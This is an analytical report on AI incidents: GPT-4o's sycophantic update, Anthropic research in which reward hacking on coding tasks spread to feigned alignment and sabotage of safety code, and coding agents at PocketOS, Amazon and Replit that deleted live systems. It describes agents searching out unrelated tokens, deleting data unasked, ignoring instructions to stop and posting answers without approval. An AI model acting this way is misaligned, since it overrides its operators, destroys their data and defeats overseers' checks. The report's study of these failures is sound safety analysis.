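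The trial with users was a small staged rollout. It went wrong because its measurements included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback and which of two answers people preferred, which are similar to the signal that had just helped train the model. A more flattering model would be expected to do well on these measurements, so the fault itself could have improved the result. In Reason's Swiss cheese model, a trial like this adds very little protection as a second slice, because its hole is in the same place as the hole in the first.

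The expert testers were the one check that did not depend on users' approval. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the hands-on testing did not flag it explicitly, and some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to its good numbers than to the vague unease of some of its experts, and later called this "the wrong call". The testers' unease is easier to trust in hindsight than it was at the time. Testers who spend weeks with new models probably often feel that something is off, and OpenAI does not report how many earlier misgivings proved unfounded.

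#### Rollback

OpenAI monitored early usage for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because they did not want to cause new problems by rushing. Because OpenAI had a known good model to return to, the flattery lasted days, whereas Anthropic needed weeks to deal with Claude's serving faults.

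OpenAI lists the kinds of harm that worried it, including emotional dependence and effects on mental health, but does not count any cases. It also admits that it had not fully recognised how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said little more than that the update had relied too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025) criticised it as "relatively thin". He much preferred the longer account of 2 May, which reminded him of a good post-mortem after an outage, except that the fault was in an AI's personality.

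OpenAI promised several changes to its release process:

- Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, can now block a release, even if the only evidence is indirect or a matter of judgement and the user trials look good.
- The process includes tests for sycophancy.
- Some updates will go first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- Hands-on testing counts for more in the final decision.
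- OpenAI will announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected the effect to be small.

The power to block a release on the basis of judgement would have stopped the April update if managers had used it. It would also be the hardest promise to keep, because the next vague complaint will again have to be weighed against good results. The sycophancy tests are more dependable, but they can only catch sycophancy.

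### When a narrow flaw spreads

GPT-4o's behaviour was predictable in the sense that the model did more of what its training rewarded. Researchers have also found that a flaw in one kind of training task can change a model's behaviour in quite different situations, an effect they call *emergent misalignment*.

In November 2025 a team at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which tests what happens when a model learns to cheat. The researchers started with a model trained only to predict text. They taught it about some ways of cheating on programming tasks, then trained it on real Anthropic coding tasks whose automatic graders it could fool. For example, it could make a program exit early with a code that the grader counted as success. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in tests that had nothing to do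 with passing a coding task. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious people and tried to sabotage the code of a safety research project.

Safety training with ordinary chat questions made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. The team found that it could fix this by preventing the cheating itself, for example by closing holes in the tasks, by making the safety training more varied, or by using *inoculation prompting*, in which the instructions during training tell the model that cheating is acceptable in that setting. With inoculation prompting, the model still learns to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely fails to appear, perhaps because the model has not learned to see itself as a rule-breaker.

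Inoculation prompting has weaknesses. In a separate study, Anthropic's alignment researchers found that a prompt that strongly brings out the unwanted behaviour tends to protect better against it, but the relationship was noisy, so it is hard to pick a good prompt before training. In some cases the protection shrank as training went on. The method also depends on somebody knowing about the flaw, so nobody would have written a prompt to inoculate GPT-2 against a reversed sign.

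The cheating experiment shows that this kind of spreading can happen in realistic coding tasks. It doesn't show how often ordinary training mistakes cause it, because the researchers chose tasks with known loopholes and told the model about ways to cheat. The sabotage and other misbehavior also occurred in tests the team had built, not in use by customers.

*Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, a preprint from October 2026, studies the reward model instead of the model it trains. The researchers fine-tuned reward models to prefer the harmful answer in 1,000 pairs of answers about a single subject, either medicine or finance. The models then also preferred harmful answers to open-ended questions on general topics. Control models were fine-tuned on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers, with the more polite answer in each pair marked as better. These models did not develop a preference for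 harmful answers, so the preference came from the content of the examples and not from the extra training itself.

The team also trained two language models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, on the same pairs, and no version of either was affected nearly as much as the reward models built from them. If this holds for larger systems, an error in the scoring model is particularly harmful, since it can affect subjects that nobody thought to check and then spread to every model trained on its scores. But the two results are not quite comparable, because the researchers measured a reward model by how often it scored one answer above the other, and a language model by which answer it assigned the higher probability. Both language models are also small by the standards of 2026, and the harmful examples were deliberate, a thousand of them with the wrong answer marked as right. An accidental fault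 would usually mix a few bad examples with good ones.

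## Amazon's Kiro and PocketOS: coding agents that deleted live systems

Grok and GPT-4o did harm through what they wrote, but a coding agent also runs commands on its operator's computer and on any system that accepts the operator's login details. It can therefore destroy something before anyone has read its output. In April 2026 an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Four months earlier, part of Amazon's cloud service failed while engineers were using its own agent, Kiro. Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about whether Kiro was to blame.

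### PocketOS, 24 April 2026

Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to Friday 24 April. PocketOS founder Jeremy Crane posted the fullest account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, on X the next day.

PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a company that rents out servers and storage. PocketOS's coding agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS had a *production* environment, the live system that customers use, and a *staging* environment for trying out changes. The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it met a credential mismatch, meaning some login details were not what the system expected. A programmer would normally correct the details or ask a colleague for the right ones. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a *volume*, a virtual disk on Railway's servers, although nobody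 had asked it to delete anything.

Deleting a volume requires a token, a string of characters that works like a password. The agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove the web addresses of its services. The agent used it in a single request to delete the volume through Railway's API, the interface through which programs send instructions to Railway. The volume held the production database, and deleting it took nine seconds.

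Railway's system did not require confirmation or check whether the volume was in use. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the API had always worked this way. It runs any valid command sent with a valid token, and companies' automated scripts depend on that. On Railway's dashboard, the same deletion took effect only after 48 hours, and customers could cancel it until then, but the API had no such delay.

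#### What the token allowed

Crane did not know that a token for managing web addresses could also delete a disk, and he writes that he would never have stored it if he had. He says that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it gives complete control, and that customers had been asking for tokens with narrower permissions for years.

Abdelwahab replies that Railway already offered narrower access. An account token gives access to everything a customer has, a workspace token to one workspace, and a project token to one project or a single environment within it. An outside app can also ask a user for specific permissions. PocketOS's token was an account token. He concedes that Railway didn't make the choice clear and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

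Both descriptions can be right. Railway let customers limit a token to one place, but Abdelwahab doesn't mention a way to limit one to a single kind of action, such as editing web addresses. Companies mostly need custom addresses for their live services, so a token for editing them might have covered production anyway. Abdelwahab doesn't say whether such a token could also have deleted production's disks.

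#### Backups and recovery

Crane writes that Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, and quotes its documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups". His newest usable copy was three months old. Abdelwahab gives a milder account, in which the deletion spread to the backups and made them look unavailable on the dashboard. A member of Railway's staff later explained in a forum thread, *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*, that the company was separating backups from volumes so that a deletion could not remove both, which supports Crane's version.

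On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect their rental cars, and the businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Businesses that had signed up in the previous three months were missing from the PocketOS database, but the separate payment system kept billing them.

Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) describes an outage of more than 30 hours, which matches the time between the deletion and Crane's post. By then PocketOS was running again on the old backup, but Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the rest. Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026) reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday 26 April, so the recent data was missing for about two days.

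Railway was able to restore the data because it keeps "disaster backups" of every customer's data at another site, in case of fire or hardware failure. Chief executive Jake Cooper told Leib that his team needed only 30 minutes once it was in contact with Crane. If so, most of the two days was spent finding out that recovery was possible. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full".

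#### The agent's explanation

When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. News headlines presented this answer as a confession.

The agent's explanation is weak evidence about the cause. A language model asked to explain itself produces text that fits the conversation, and the agent was answering an angry customer. Railway confirms the command, the type of token and the immediate deletion, so only the reason the agent ran the command depends on its own account. Neither company has explained why an agent working in staging had the identifier of a production disk.

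In its answer, the agent quoted a rule against running destructive "git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, and a request to delete a disk is not a git command, so the rule, read literally, did not cover what happened. Crane adds that the project had its own safety rules. Cursor also advertised guardrails that could stop commands from destroying production systems. Those guardrails may have had trouble catching the deletion because it looked like an ordinary web request, with the word for deletion inside the message.

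Crane also points to an earlier Cursor failure, in December 2025, when a user told the agent not to run anything. The agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A Cursor employee admitted to a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to keep an agent from changing anything until the user approves.

ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment on the PocketOS deletion, according to Leib, but Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either company by the time the data was restored. Railway responded at length, with Cooper blaming both a "rogue customer AI" that had a token with full permissions and an old part of the API that lacked the deletion delay. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), published on 1 May, announced that customers could now undo deletions made through the API for 48 hours, as they could on the dashboard. Railway also delayed the deletion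 of backups and promised to make clearer what each token allows.

### Amazon's Kiro, December 2025

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon sells to programmers and that its own engineers use. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, had suffered at least two outages involving its AI tools. According to the report, as summarised in The Standard's *Amazon's cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*, engineers allowed Kiro to make certain changes in mid-December, the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a system that customers used was interrupted for 13 hours. A senior Amazon employee, quoted in The Stack's *AWS adds safeguards, denies AI agent caused outage*, told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve the issue "without intervention" and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

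Amazon replied the next day in a blog post titled *Correcting the Financial Times report about AWS, Kiro, and AI*. It attributed the interruption to user error, specifically a misconfigured role, which in AWS is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on to do a job. The company wrote that the event affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of its 39 regions. It said that computing, storage, databases and AI services kept working, and that no customer contacted it about the interruption. It also said that any developer tool, with or without AI, or a person working by hand could have caused the same problem. Amazon added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production, and said it did so to learn from the event, not because the impact was large. It called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

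Amazon told the press that the region was one of two in mainland China, that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and that it was "a coincidence that AI tools were involved", The Decoder reports. The company said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that users decide which actions it may take, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*.

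The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. In its published reply, Amazon does not deny that Kiro deleted and recreated the environment. Amazon names the latent condition, a role with too many permissions, while the newspaper's sources name the trigger, the agent's choice of command. Both were necessary for the outage. "Coincidence" would be a fair word if an engineer had ordered the deletion and Kiro had only carried it out, but Amazon doesn't say who chose the command, and the newspaper's sources say the agent did.

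Amazon's fix also fits the newspaper's version better than its own. Correcting the role would have been enough if a wrong role had been the only problem, but Amazon also began requiring peer review of access to production, which makes most sense if nobody had been checking. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* reports that Kiro had the same permissions as its operator and could make the change without anyone else's approval. The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the new rule covers agents.

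Amazon is more convincing about the size of the incident, because it names the service and the region. However, it calls a 13-hour interruption "brief" and doesn't give the duration. Its statements about the second incident are harder to reconcile. It told the press that the incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", which implies that something did happen, and then called the claim of a second event affecting AWS false. Both statements could be true if the incident affected only an internal system.

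Amazon has a product to protect, and the newspaper's sources were anonymous. Amazon reviews such incidents internally through its Correction of Error process, and a published review could probably settle who chose the command. Until then, the most likely explanation is that the agent chose a drastic fix for a small problem and a badly configured role allowed it. No evidence connects an agent to the much larger AWS outage of October 2025. Fortune (2026) describes a separate dispute over AI's part in the March 2026 outages of Amazon's shopping business.

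### Replit and later cases

Replit, a service for building software with an AI agent, had a similar accident in July 2025. The agent reportedly deleted a company's live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system. It then apologised for "a catastrophic failure on my part", as Nolan (2025) reports in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*. The freeze was evidently only an instruction and did not block changes, since the agent's command still worked.

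Such reports have continued with newer models. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's production database for a test database and destroyed it, and that the backups saved only part of the data. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation from September 2026 that Claude Code deleted a developer's files at that speed. Each is a single report, and they don't show how often agents delete things by mistake.

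At PocketOS and, according to the Financial Times, at Amazon, the agent ran into a routine problem and deleted the system that contained it. This is often good practice in a staging environment, where programmers keep nothing of value and can rebuild everything in minutes. It is disastrous in production, but the command can look the same in both. The agents' commands were valid and didn't bypass any protection, so the systems that received them had no reason to reject them.

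Each agent also had more access than its task required. Nobody had time to step in, which is an example of what accident researchers call tight coupling. A programmer watching the PocketOS agent would have had nine seconds to read an unfamiliar command, realise that it referred to the live database and stop it.

### Would a person have done the same?

Amazon claims that its December incident could have happened to anyone with the same permissions. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a post on Railway's help forum, describes a similar case. On 13 April 2026, a customer deleted a production volume with the same command used in the PocketOS deletion eleven days later. The customer doesn't mention whether an AI tool was involved.

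| | Customer, 13 April | PocketOS agent, 24 April |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | Two volumes attached in the same place, so the database would not start | Login details that did not match |
| Was deletion part of the plan? | Yes, of one of the two volumes | No |
| Mistake | Picked the volume with the live data | By its own account, assumed that only staging would be affected |
| Railway's response | Told the customer that the deletion was permanent | Restored the data from a disaster backup |

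The customer's case shows that this kind of data loss did not require an agent acting on its own. A person trying to repair a database chose the wrong one of two disks and lost everything on it. Railway's staff also knew about the gap before the PocketOS incident, since an employee had told the customer that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard and that the documentation described deletions through the API as permanent. The thread ends without a recovery, so it is unclear whether a disaster backup could have saved this customer's data too.

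But the customer had set out to delete a disk, while the PocketOS agent had a login problem. It looked through unrelated files for a token that nobody had given it, then used the token in a way its owner never intended. A new employee who did that would have broken a norm most programmers take for granted. Abdelwahab argues more broadly that a person knows production and staging are different even when the API treats them alike, and stops and asks for help after a mistake. An agent, he writes, tends to keep going and may make things worse.

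That gives people too much credit, as the 13 April case shows. Abdelwahab also had a reason to emphasize the peculiarities of agents, because they draw attention away from his company's API. Amazon, by contrast, sells Kiro, so it prefers an explanation based on access.

The number of accidents depends on the number of commands as well as the judgement behind them. If a company's engineers run 50,000 commands a year on its live systems, and one command in 100,000 destroys something important, they will have such an accident about once every two years. If agents then run 2.5 million commands a year with the same error rate, the company will have about 25 accidents a year. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That may be true per command even if the tools led to more accidents overall, but Amazon published neither the error rate nor the total.

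So a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage, and someone probably did. But the evidence does not show that a person would have been as likely to do it, at least at PocketOS.

### Limiting what an agent can reach

*Least privilege* means giving a person or program only the access its task needs. The principle is much older than AI agents, and people get away with ignoring it because they usually know what a token is for. PocketOS's token did no harm as long as its users only wanted to change web addresses.

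Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* quotes Crane's reply to critics who complained that PocketOS had given its agent too much access: "Didn't give it access, it found it". This is a weak defence, but it describes the problem very well. An agent on a programmer's computer can usually read the programmer's files, so its real access includes every password and token stored in them. Companies that want to apply least privilege to an agent have to count everything it could find as access. The most direct way to limit that access is to run the agent on a separate machine or account that holds no other credentials. At Amazon, the agent's excess access came from the engineer's role, so giving the agent a separate, narrower role would have limited it.

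Railway recommends that agents connect through its MCP server, a service built for AI tools. Abdelwahab explains that the user logs in through a browser and picks the projects the agent may touch. The tokens expire quickly and are never stored in a file, and the agent can use only a fixed set of tools. An agent could still cause an accident if one of those tools deletes things, and one that finds an old token on the disk could still call the API directly, as the PocketOS agent did. Abdelwahab's conclusion that an agent cannot "go rogue" through the MCP server therefore goes too far. Crane distrusts the server because, he writes, Railway built it on the same permissions.

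Railway's built-in agent is supposed to hold every destructive change until the user has reviewed it. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a customer, johanstivenrengifo, says the agent deleted the database and its disk after johanstivenrengifo asked it to analyse a connection error. Nobody has confirmed the complaint, and Railway's staff did not reply in the thread.

### Making deletion slow

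Least privilege is never perfect, because some tasks require permission to delete. Crane therefore wants every destructive operation to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. One of his examples, typing the name of the volume, doesn't meet this requirement because an agent can type, but a message to somebody's phone would. However, a person who approves dozens of harmless requests a day will soon approve them without reading, which is the complacency that the NTSB described in Uber's test drivers. A reader commenting on the Tom's Hardware article described programmers who set their agents to confirm everything automatically.

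Railway's delay avoids this problem because it doesn't need anyone's attention when the command runs. Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive within 10 minutes of the deletion. With a 48-hour window, Crane would have had more than 47 hours left to undo it, and his customers might have lost only minutes of service. The delay works well here because people quickly notice a missing database. If an agent deleted an archive that a company opens once a year, the 48 hours could pass without anyone noticing.

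The delay also covers only some kinds of deletion. A customer who ran a children's science business in Atlantic Canada lost the contents of a production database to a command run inside the database, which left the storage volume in place. After reading how Railway rescued PocketOS, the customer asked for the same check in a forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. Railway's staff replied that these were "two very different scenarios", because its safeguards apply when somebody deletes the volume.

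## Meta, Amazon and the outages of November 2026: people acting on AI output

Narrower permissions would have stopped the PocketOS agent, and probably Kiro at Amazon, because both agents ran commands themselves. But an agent that can't change anything itself can still cause damage if someone with permission to make changes follows its advice. This happened in March 2026 at Meta and, by Amazon's account, at Amazon's online shop. In November, politicians and bank executives linked AI less directly to a run of outages, arguing that AI tools had found so many security flaws that engineers were rushing to fix them and breaking other things.

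### Meta: an answer nobody had approved

A Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer asked an in-house AI agent to analyse it. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. The answer was wrong, and another employee acted on it. For almost two hours, engineers had access to large amounts of sensitive company and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta classed the event as "SEV1", the second-highest level on its scale for security incidents, according to Futurism, citing The Information and The Verge.

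Meta blamed human error. A spokesperson told The Verge that nobody had mishandled user data and that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". The employee who followed the advice could have avoided the incident by knowing better or by checking. A footer labelled the answer as coming from a bot, and a reply in the thread showed that the employee dealing with the bot knew this.

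That is accurate about who changed the access, but it leaves out that the agent posted the answer. Posting an answer for colleagues to use is an action, and the engineer who requested the analysis had not agreed to it. If the agent had shown its answer only to that engineer, the engineer could have checked it first, but might also have missed the mistake.

The footer is also a weaker safeguard than Meta suggests. If the employee who followed the advice knew it came from a bot, the warning did not work. Automation complacency, the problem with Uber's test drivers, may explain why.

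Futurism doesn't report what the advice was or how Meta noticed the mistake. But one wrong answer was apparently enough to expose the data to many people. That weakness existed before the agent gave its advice, and bad advice from a human colleague could have exposed the data too. Excessive access produces no error messages, which may help explain why the exposure lasted nearly two hours.

A month earlier Summer Yue, whom Futurism describes as Meta's director of AI safety, had admitted that an agent with control of her computer nearly emptied her inbox while ignoring her instructions to stop. Taking away that control would have protected her inbox, but it would not have helped on the forum, where the agent only needed to be able to post.

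### Amazon's shop: advice from an outdated page

Amazon's retail website had several serious outages in one week of March 2026. During a six-hour outage, millions of customers could not check out, open their accounts or see prices. *Governing AI Agents*, a commentary from the Wharton School, gives two versions of the cause.

One version comes from Amazon's internal documents, in which staff described a "trend of incidents" connected with "Gen-AI assisted changes", meaning changes programmers made with the help of generative AI. Futurism reports that Amazon's leaders used the same phrase in a meeting that month and admitted that such changes were disrupting the shopping business. The other comes from Amazon's public statement, in which the company said that only one of the incidents directly involved AI tools, and that AI-written code was not the root cause of that one. It said an engineer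 had acted on "inaccurate advice that an AI agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki".

According to the public account, the error began with people. Somebody wrote a wiki page that was presumably correct at the time, but nobody updated it when the system changed. The outdated page became a latent condition. The agent drew a conclusion from it, and the engineer acted on that conclusion in the live shop.

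Wharton calls this a hallucination, but that word usually means something false that a model has made up, and the agent may have correctly reported a wrong page. "Inferred" suggests that it added a step of its own, though Amazon doesn't say how large a step. The difference affects the remedy, because a model that makes up less will still repeat an old page unless it checks the page against the running system. Wharton's proposal to make agents cite up-to-date sources is more useful. An engineer who opens an old page may notice its date or a reference to a tool the company no longer uses, but the agent's summary can leave out both.

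The two versions disagree about the number of incidents, since a trend needs more than one. Both could be true if staff counted every failed change that AI had helped with, while the public statement covered only failures in which the AI's contribution was wrong. Only the staff count would then include a change that AI mostly wrote but that failed because of the programmer's own mistake. To choose between the versions, outsiders would need the list of incidents and Amazon's definition of "directly" involving AI. Wharton does not specify whether the wiki caused the six-hour outage or one of the shorter ones.

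Amazon responded by requiring senior engineers to review more AI-assisted changes. This addresses the problem described in the internal documents better than the one in the public statement. There was a similar mismatch after the Kiro outage. An engineer who reads bad advice and then types the change by hand may not think of it as AI-assisted, so the change might never reach a senior reviewer. If it did, the reviewer would have to know that the wiki was out of date to catch the mistake.

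### The outages of November 2026

*Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) lists nine organisations whose outages made the news between 12 and 17 November. According to the reporting he collected, none of the outages involved a cyberattack. The theory that links some of them to AI starts with AI models finding security flaws faster than people do. Software makers then publish patches, which are updates that close the flaws. Attackers can learn about the same flaws and have equally powerful tools, so organisations install the patches before testing them properly, and some patches break the systems they were meant to protect.

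Two claims made the theory prominent. Slashdot's *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages* (2026) quotes a Washington Sun report, based on three sources, that Wall Street executives and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying for the US government, had given members of Congress this explanation. According to Forlini's *A failure of implementation* (2026), a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the vice chair of the Senate's intelligence committee, also linked botched patches to the NSA's outage and to the "banking outages".

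The organisations themselves confirmed much less.

| Organisation | What it or its officials confirmed | What others inferred or reported |
|---|---|---|
| NSA, 17 November | Maintenance, which the intelligence chief described as patches for the programming language PHP | AI had found the flaws |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | A software bug in hardware that the bank runs itself | The bug came from a hurried security patch |
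| Wells Fargo, 16 November | Technical problems | A hurried security patch |
| Bank of America, 16 November | Its own systems worked normally | It had an outage too |
| Apple, 17 November | An internal update | The update was part of the same rush |

#### The NSA

NSANet, the network NSA staff use to exchange classified information, began to fail intermittently on 17 November, and the agency closed its Maryland headquarters to most employees by the evening. Information Age's *NSA outage raises questions over global IT failures* reports that the NSA attributed the "temporary degradation" to "scheduled routine maintenance". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that administrators had been patching PHP, which many websites and internal web tools use, and that some systems did not come back up as expected. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software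 vulnerability* reports that multiple sources gave the same cause.

Managers kept staggering arrivals even after the NSA's network was working again because logins put the most strain on it, according to a source in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026). A backlog of logins arriving at once had similarly caused Cloudflare's dashboard to struggle a second time. The NSA was mostly back to normal on 20 November after three days of disruption (Matishak, 2026, *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*).

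Patching is therefore well supported as the cause, and Hochstein found that the NSA outage was the only one of the nine explicitly reported to involve patching. The evidence that AI found the flaws is weaker. People had been finding flaws in PHP for decades without AI, and on 18 November Matishak wrote that it was still unknown whether AI or people had found these. The Washington Sun's sources say it was AI. Even if they are right, AI affected when the NSA needed the patch and how urgent it seemed, but the failure to restart came from the patch, the old systems, or both.

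#### The banks

Problems at JPMorgan Chase on 16 November delayed transfers, and some customers said they could not withdraw cash at branches. The bank said there was no evidence that the bug was "cyber-related". Bloomberg later reported that the bank had withdrawn a faulty update to its mainframes, the large central computers that process its transactions, according to a second-hand summary in eju.tv's *Los bancos se apresuran a blindarse por temor a una oleada* (2026). The summary describes the failure as an example of banks rushing to update old systems, but does not state that this update closed a security flaw. RadarOnline's *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent Defends Bank Resilience After Outages* (2026) also notes that the bank's public explanation mentioned a bug, not a failed security patch.

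The "banking outages" may have been mostly one failure at JPMorgan and its knock-on effects, since many payments involve two banks. Customers of Bank of America, Wells Fargo and U.S. Bank reported difficulties on the same day. Daitzman reports in *A Week of Failures Exposes America's Digital Fragility* that Chase expected delays in any transaction it was party to, that U.S. Bank said it was not directly affected, and that Bank of America said its systems were operating normally. The operator of Zelle, a service for sending money between American bank accounts, said the same of its own network. Of the three banks whose customers reported difficulties, only Wells Fargo acknowledged technical problems. Forlini nevertheless lists Bank of America among the banks that had outages.

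Brian Moynihan, the head of Bank of America, made the strongest statement on the record. *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 24 November 2026) reports that he blamed the recent glitches at banks on real-time AI security patching. Moynihan should know how much patching large banks are doing. Forlini cites a report that his bank had hired 1,000 contractors, on top of 3,000 employees, to repair flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model. But if Bank of America's systems worked normally on 16 November, he was not describing a failure of his own bank that day, and he may not know what was in JPMorgan's update.

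US officials partly supported the patch theory and partly contradicted it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent compared the glitches to the sore arm after a vaccination. Jonathan Gould, whose agency regulates national banks, called the JPMorgan failure "an isolated incident", though his staff plan to examine it in depth. Clayton told the House of Representatives that there was "no indication" that the outages were related. He could be right even if patches caused several of them, because organisations can face the same pressure to hurry without sharing a fault. However, his testimony does not support a single explanation for the whole week.

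Late in the month the evidence was still scattered. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that she was "fairly confident" in the theory that patching had caused the outages, but that there was "no smoking-gun explanation" (*US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*). Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, complained that nobody had fully explained the outages.

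### More flaws, faster repairs

There is good evidence of pressure to patch, whatever happened at JPMorgan. The US government's vulnerability database recorded more than 100,000 flaws from the start of 2026 to November. More than 17,000 of them came in October, about four times as many as in October 2025, according to eju.tv. Khaleej Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* (2026) cites a count by the security company Qualys that Microsoft fixed over 1,200 flaws in November. That was nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, which implies only about 60 in November 2025.

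These figures overstate the growth in risky changes. One update can fix hundreds of flaws, so a customer who installs Microsoft's monthly updates does not have 20 times as many updates to install. But each update changes more code and is harder to test. The counts also don't show how many of the flaws were found by AI.

Rushed updates add to the problem. Companies used to spend days or weeks checking that an update would not disrupt other systems. Yuval Itzchakov, a founder of a security company, told Khaleej Times that emergency patches now reach core infrastructure within hours, often without full testing. These patches change components that everything else depends on, such as the kernel, the central part of an operating system.

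Volume and haste multiply each other, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a bank installs 40 updates a month, that one in 200 would cause an outage, and that testing catches nine out of ten of the bad ones. The bank can expect

40 × 1/200 × 1/10 = 0.02 outages a month

or about one every four years. If it installs four times as many updates and shorter tests catch only half of the bad ones, it can expect

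160 × 1/200 × 1/2 = 0.4 outages a month

or one every ten weeks or so. The updates are no worse than before, but there are 20 times as many outages.

Security specialists disagree about whether organisations could have avoided this. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that it was "a failure of implementation", because the person who approves a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems the patch affects. The engineers at Meta and Amazon had the same problem with an AI's advice. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a nonprofit, considers it a necessary phase. He compares it to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is disruptive but better than a collapse, and he hopes there will be fewer new flaws once the underlying software is sounder.

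Steinhauer's comparison depends on how many of the flaws are dangerous. Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck told Khaleej Times that attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 of the 100,000 flaws published in 2026, or about 1.4 percent. Testing the patches for most of the others for an extra week might have done no harm. But nobody knows in advance which flaws attackers will choose, some attacks go unnoticed, and the share exploited would probably rise if everyone patched more slowly. The figure is a reason to sort patches by urgency, but it doesn't prove that organisations were wrong to hurry.

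Haste is only one possible explanation for the outages. Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, said that organisations were putting new technology on top of very old computer systems. Bill Woodcock of Packet Clearing House, an organisation that supports internet infrastructure, blamed staff cuts. He said that companies that have lost their mid-level technical workers are vulnerable to small failures that spread.

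### Microsoft, 12 November: a cascade without AI

Microsoft's outage is the best documented of the series, and the company ruled out AI as a cause. Outlook, Teams and other workplace services failed worldwide, and full recovery took more than 24 hours. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* summarises the company's preliminary report, and Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* adds details from the full report.

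In July, Microsoft had introduced a defect into the software of its gateway servers, which pass network traffic to services such as Exchange Online, the system behind its business email. The defect had no effect for four months because only unusual conditions could trigger it. On 12 November, about 14 percent of the gateway capacity was already offline for an unrelated reason. Microsoft then moved Teams traffic to the Exchange Online gateways during planned maintenance, at North America's busiest time of day. This was a routine "failover", a switch from one set of servers to another. The extra load triggered the defect, and servers stopped responding.

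The system then sent the failed servers' traffic to the servers that were still healthy. This normally protects users, but here it spread the failure. If the remaining servers share traffic evenly, the load on each is its normal load divided by the fraction of servers still working.

| Servers working | Load on each, compared with normal |
|---|---|
| 100 percent | 1 |
| 86 percent | 1.16 |
| 70 percent | 1.43 |
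| 50 percent | 2 |
| 20 percent | 5 |

At the worst point, more than 80 percent of the gateway servers were unresponsive. The table is a simplification, since Microsoft's traffic was probably uneven and had grown with the Teams failover, but it shows that such a cascade speeds up because each server that fails makes the next failure more likely. The problem became global because a separate mechanism that should have contained it also failed.

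Recovery was slow because engineers had to find a defect that nobody had noticed for months, then restart the affected servers twice, once so they could apply the fix and again to activate it. Customers lost no email, because the messages waited in a queue. Microsoft plans smaller failure zones, separate shares of gateway capacity, and changes to how traffic moves when servers fail. Its president, Brad Smith, said on 22 November that nine corrective measures were in place and 13 more were planned.

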